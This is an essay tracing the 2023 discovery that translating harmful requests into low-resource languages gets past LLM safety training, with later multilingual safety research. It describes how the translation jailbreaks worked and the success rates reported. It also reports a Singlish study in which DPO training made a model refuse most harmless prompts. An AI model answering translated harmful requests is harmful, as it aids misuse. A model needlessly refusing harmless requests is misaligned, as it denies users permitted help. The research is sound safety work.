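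All three October studies concentrated on American models. The exception was SeaLLM-v2, one of the extra models in the MultiJail study, which Alibaba's researchers had built themselves. XSafety tested no Chinese model, although some of its team worked at the Chinese company Tencent. So the groups were mainly checking whether the world's best-known chatbots worked safely in other languages, rather than checking products from their own regions.

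### Nine days in October 2023

XSafety was the first of the three papers submitted to arXiv, a public server where researchers usually post a paper months before a conference publishes it. arXiv numbers papers in order of arrival, and XSafety has the lowest number.

| Study | Posted | Formal publication |
|---|---|---|
| XSafety | 2 October 2023 | ACL volume, August 2024 |
| Brown | 3 October 2023 | NeurIPS workshop, December 2023 |
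| MultiJail | 10 October 2023 | ICLR, May 2024 |

The Brown team nevertheless calls the other work concurrent and slightly later. MultiJail was submitted later, but XSafety was submitted a day earlier. arXiv releases new papers in daily batches, so two papers submitted a day apart can reach readers on the same evening. The Brown paper's citation of MultiJail must have been added in a revision, since MultiJail wasn't public on 3 October.

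A day's difference doesn't show who had the idea first, and the groups almost certainly worked independently. The Brown team's reference list includes web pages it consulted between 11 and 14 September. Deng and colleagues chose the jailbreak for their second scenario using a popularity count dated 1 September. They created the public repository for their data on 7 October, four days after the Brown paper appeared. Even a week would have been far too little time for native speakers to translate 2,835 requests and for the team to test several models on them.

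Each group has some claim to be first. The XSafety paper describes its benchmark as the first multilingual safety benchmark for large language models. Deng and colleagues describe MultiJail as the first manually created multilingual jailbreak dataset. Yong writes on his website that he discovered that low-resource languages can jailbreak GPT-4. All three claims can be true because each is narrow. XSafety covers safety in general, not only refusal, MultiJail's claim depends on its use of human translators, and Yong's concerns only GPT-4, which XSafety didn't test.

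### What researchers knew before October

Seven months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed in a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, that its safeguards were "mostly designed, built, and tested primarily in English", from a US-centric point of view. Most of the pretraining data and most of the data for training the model's behaviour were also in English. OpenAI wrote that some evidence suggested the safeguards carried over to other languages, but that it had not tested this robustly.

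The footnote's example of a likely error is a system that wrongly labels text as hateful because it misreads another culture or language. That is excessive caution, whereas the October studies found too little caution. A reader in March 2023 would have learned from the footnote that nobody had checked properly, but not that GPT-4 might answer a request in Zulu that it refused in English.

In July, Wei and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the reason to expect safety training to fail, which they called mismatched generalization, and listed translation among the inputs that might cause such a failure. Their work influenced the October papers. Deng and colleagues took their three response labels from Wei and colleagues and credited them with the idea of an attacker who tries several languages in turn. The Brown team also counted a request as successful if it worked in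 any language in a group.

A second line of work came from people interested in unusual kinds of text. In August 2023, a group posted a study which found that GPT-4's safety training did not reliably cover conversations in cipher. Five of its seven authors also worked on XSafety, which had seven authors too. These five had already seen refusals fail on one kind of input that safety training had neglected, and ordinary languages were a natural next thing to try.

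Safety research on other languages was older still, though most of it concerned what people write rather than what a chatbot refuses. The 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues found six safety papers from 2020 to 2022 in the main language technology venues that covered a language other than English. Examples from that period include studies of disinformation on Bulgarian social media and offensive language on Nepali social media. The Tsinghua test of April 2023 examined chatbots, but it had no English version, so it couldn't reveal a gap. The new step in October was to send a model the same harmful request in many languages and compare the responses.

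### Whose result people took up

The Brown study got the publicity. It won the Best Paper Award at its NeurIPS workshop, out of 121 submissions, according to Brown CS's *Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini, And Stephen Bach Earn A Socially Responsible Language* (2024). New Scientist covered it on 24 October 2023. The technology sites ITPro and The Decoder also covered it, as did Slator, which serves the translation industry. In February 2024 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary that Yong had written for general readers.

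MultiJail passed review for the main programme of ICLR, which may be at least as strong an endorsement as a workshop's best paper award. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference and are usually easier to get into, though a best paper award is easier to report than an acceptance.

The 79% figure probably also helped put the problem on the agenda. The Decoder reported that GPT-4 had given usable answers 79% of the time in rare languages such as Zulu, although that is the combined rate over four languages. The Brown researchers encouraged this reading in a statement that Brown CS quotes, where they describe translating one request into "a low-resource language" and give the chance of success as 79%.

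The comparable figure in MultiJail is much smaller. For 23% of the requests, GPT-4 gave an unsafe response in at least one of three low-resource languages. The two studies used different requests and a different number of languages, but most of the gap comes from their choice of languages. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are scarce in pretraining text, but GPT-4 handled them far better than Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The press might have shown much less interest if MultiJail had been the only one of the two to appear that month.

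Other researchers, however, made more use of MultiJail itself. At least five later studies used its requests to train or test models: one each by Zhao, Qin, Miao and Zhang, all with colleagues, and the Stanford study of newer models. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a sixth, in which Shin and Hwang copied safety-related layers from one model into another and tested the result on MultiJail. All six date from 2025 or 2026. In January 2025, before most of this reuse, the MultiJail repository had 64 stars, which work like bookmarks, and six copies made by other users, which are modest numbers for a dataset over a year old.

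XSafety had fewer direct successors. *Soteria* used it for testing, Zhang and colleagues used it for training, and the Stanford group ran part of it to check whether their MultiJail findings held on other data. The Brown study left no comparable dataset because it took its requests from AdvBench, a public English list, and translated them with Google. Its method was widely repeated, though. Research groups at Johns Hopkins, Munich and Abu Dhabi all machine-translated AdvBench requests, but it is hard to say whether they got the idea from the Brown paper or just picked the most familiar list.

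Documents written for policymakers don't consistently show which studies were influential. Cohere builds multilingual models, and its *Translating Safety* cites both the Brown study and MultiJail, but several industry and government documents from 2025 and 2026 cite one of the three studies or none.

Citation practice has also changed the apparent order of events. Reference lists normally give the year of formal publication, so the Brown study appears as 2023 and both XSafety and MultiJail as 2024. Lemofouet and colleagues present the Brown study as early evidence and then introduce MultiJail as "building on this". The submission dates rule out the conclusion a reader would draw from such reviews alone, that an American university found the problem and groups in Asia followed it up a year later.

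### Whether someone else would have found it

Three groups with no sign of contact posted much the same finding within nine days, which is good evidence that the finding didn't depend on any one of them. XSafety was already public when the Brown paper appeared on 3 October, and the Brown paper would have appeared then even without XSafety and MultiJail. The tools and ideas were available to everyone. GPT-4 and ChatGPT were on sale, Google Translate was free, and Wei and colleagues had published the argument.

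The Brown study used Google Translate for both the requests and the responses, so nobody needed to know Zulu or Hmong. An English-speaking team anywhere could have run it, and the Johns Hopkins team ran much the same test three months later. The Brown result was the most striking of the three, and it did not depend on working in Asia or having a first language other than English.

XSafety relied on the Tsinghua group's Chinese prompts, which American developers were less likely to have trained on. MultiJail needed native speakers of nine languages. Alibaba's own work on a Southeast Asian model supplied a comparison that no American group had available.

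Deng and colleagues' work also makes the Brown result more believable. They found that replacing their human translations with Google's barely changed the unsafe rate, so it is less likely that machine translation skewed the Brown result by garbling the requests. Their check didn't cover Hmong or Guarani, though.

The experiment was easy to run, and OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that it had not tested its safeguards robustly in other languages. The general theory was in print by July, yet for seven months after OpenAI's statement no English-centred group published the test. Most of the people who did publish it, in Providence as well as in Hong Kong and Singapore, had already worked on multilingual models or unusual text. Three groups and seven months are too little evidence to conclude that mainstream safety research would have missed the problem for long, but they do suggest that the languages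 people already studied mattered more than where they worked.

The most defensible claim is that researchers who studied languages other than English, most of them working in Asia, put the problem on the agenda. They probably brought it forward by months rather than years. The groups in Asia did more to improve the evidence than to discover the problem, and an American university did the most to make it famous.

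### How much research followed

If the October studies put the problem on the agenda, safety research should have become less dominated by English afterwards. The survey by Yong and colleagues allows a rough check up to 2024. They collected papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which publish much of the research on language technology. They kept those whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", discarded the 28% unrelated to language model safety, and recorded which languages each remaining paper covered.

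| Year | English only | Any other language | Share covering another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

The number of papers covering a language other than English more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, but English-only papers grew at almost exactly the same rate, so the multilingual share barely changed. The October studies may have prompted some of the 35 papers, but safety research of every kind was growing quickly. The share might have fallen without those studies, but that can't be determined from the counts.

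Yong and colleagues describe the language gap as growing, and in absolute numbers it did: English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. They also write that the increase was disproportionately in English-only research, but their own counts don't support this. English-only papers multiplied by about 20 over the four years and the others by 35, though the others started from a single paper. It is fairer to say that English-only papers made up roughly three quarters of the field throughout.

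Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. The survey also found that most other languages appear only in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered around 30 languages. A study that broad can report a rate for Afrikaans but is unlikely to detect a harm that exists mainly in South Africa. Half of the English-only papers never stated which language they studied, while every paper on another language did.

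The survey leaves out NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the big machine learning conferences, so of the three October studies it counts only XSafety. It also leaves out papers that exist only as preprints. Yong and colleagues chose the ACL venues because they expected them to be the most linguistically diverse, so English is probably even more dominant elsewhere. But work on hate speech or disinformation in smaller languages often isn't labeled as safety research, and the keyword filter would miss it. The survey also omits safety research published in Chinese or Japanese journals, because the ACL venues publish in English.

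In their survey, Yong and colleagues treat workshops as a more accessible route for work on other languages, because 25% of the papers on a single non-English language appeared in one, against 17% of English-only papers. At most 49 papers could belong to the non-English group, so the difference comes to four papers or fewer, which is too small to show that conferences are less accessible to such work. Yong and colleagues also suggest that organisers could publish the information authors already give about which languages they studied when they submit a paper, so nobody would have to count by hand.

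Yong did some of this work inside companies. In September 2023, just before the Brown paper appeared, he joined a team testing Cohere's multilingual model Aya. His CV also lists research at Meta in 2024 on multilingual safety and fine-tuning.

### Extensions in Southeast Asia, Europe and Africa

Singapore's government technology agency took up the problem for Singlish, a local creole that combines English with elements of Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) cite the Brown and Johns Hopkins studies as their starting point. They objected to machine-translated training data and used text from Singaporean forums instead. They retrained a version of Llama 3 adapted for Southeast Asia on 25,000 examples, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless ones, and compared several methods.

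| Training | Toxic responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labelled good or bad. DPO needs a good and a bad response to the same prompt, and the group had such pairs only for harmful prompts. The model trained with DPO alone therefore learned to refuse most prompts, including more than two thirds of the harmless ones. When the group applied KTO after supervised fine-tuning but used only harmful prompts for it, needless refusals rose to 30.6%, so the lack of harmless examples was the main cause.

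The Singlish experiment is a good reason to check whether the models trained by Krasnodębska and colleagues also refuse more harmless requests. They too used DPO on harmful requests alone, and they didn't count refusals of harmless ones. Their models had a different starting point, so any increase may have been much smaller.

The abstract of *Safe at the Margins* reports a 99% cut in toxicity, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat the figure in their review. But the measured toxicity rate fell by 83%, from 50.5% to 8.7%. The share of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse did fall by more than 99%. The model refused 99.6% of the prompts, yet 8.7% of its responses counted as toxic, possibly because the detector reacted to refusals that repeated the offensive words.

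In Europe, Krasnodębska and colleagues work at NASK, a Polish national research institute, and at University College London. To build their dataset RefusEU, they took an earlier Polish dataset and translated its crime categories, request styles and instructions for generating prompts into eleven other languages, including English. As in XSafety, the English version is a translation. They motivate the work with a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were exclusively in English. They also describe a 2024 study in which Kanepajs and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the French company Mistral's largest model in all 24 official EU languages. Jailbreaks tended to succeed more often in the languages with fewer resources.

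The African work is more recent, and much of it comes from one network. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues has authors at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, Bayero University Kano in Nigeria and the University of Pretoria, as well as in Europe and the United States. Two of them, Lemofouet and Anyanwu, also ran the test in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and two others, Oppong and Sahil, ran the study of four African languages inside open models.

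They searched three databases, including arXiv, so their review covers preprints that the ACL survey leaves out. They kept 50 studies from about 1,500 records, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for part of the screening. They criticize earlier reviews for folding African languages into a general "low-resource" category, which hides some real differences. For instance, mixing two languages in one message appears in the jailbreak literature as an attack, but it is how people ordinarily write in much of Africa.

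The review found fewer safety tests for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions. Its search terms named Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic but no Asian or European language, which should have tilted the results towards Africa. So the shortage is probably real, and may be worse than the review suggests.
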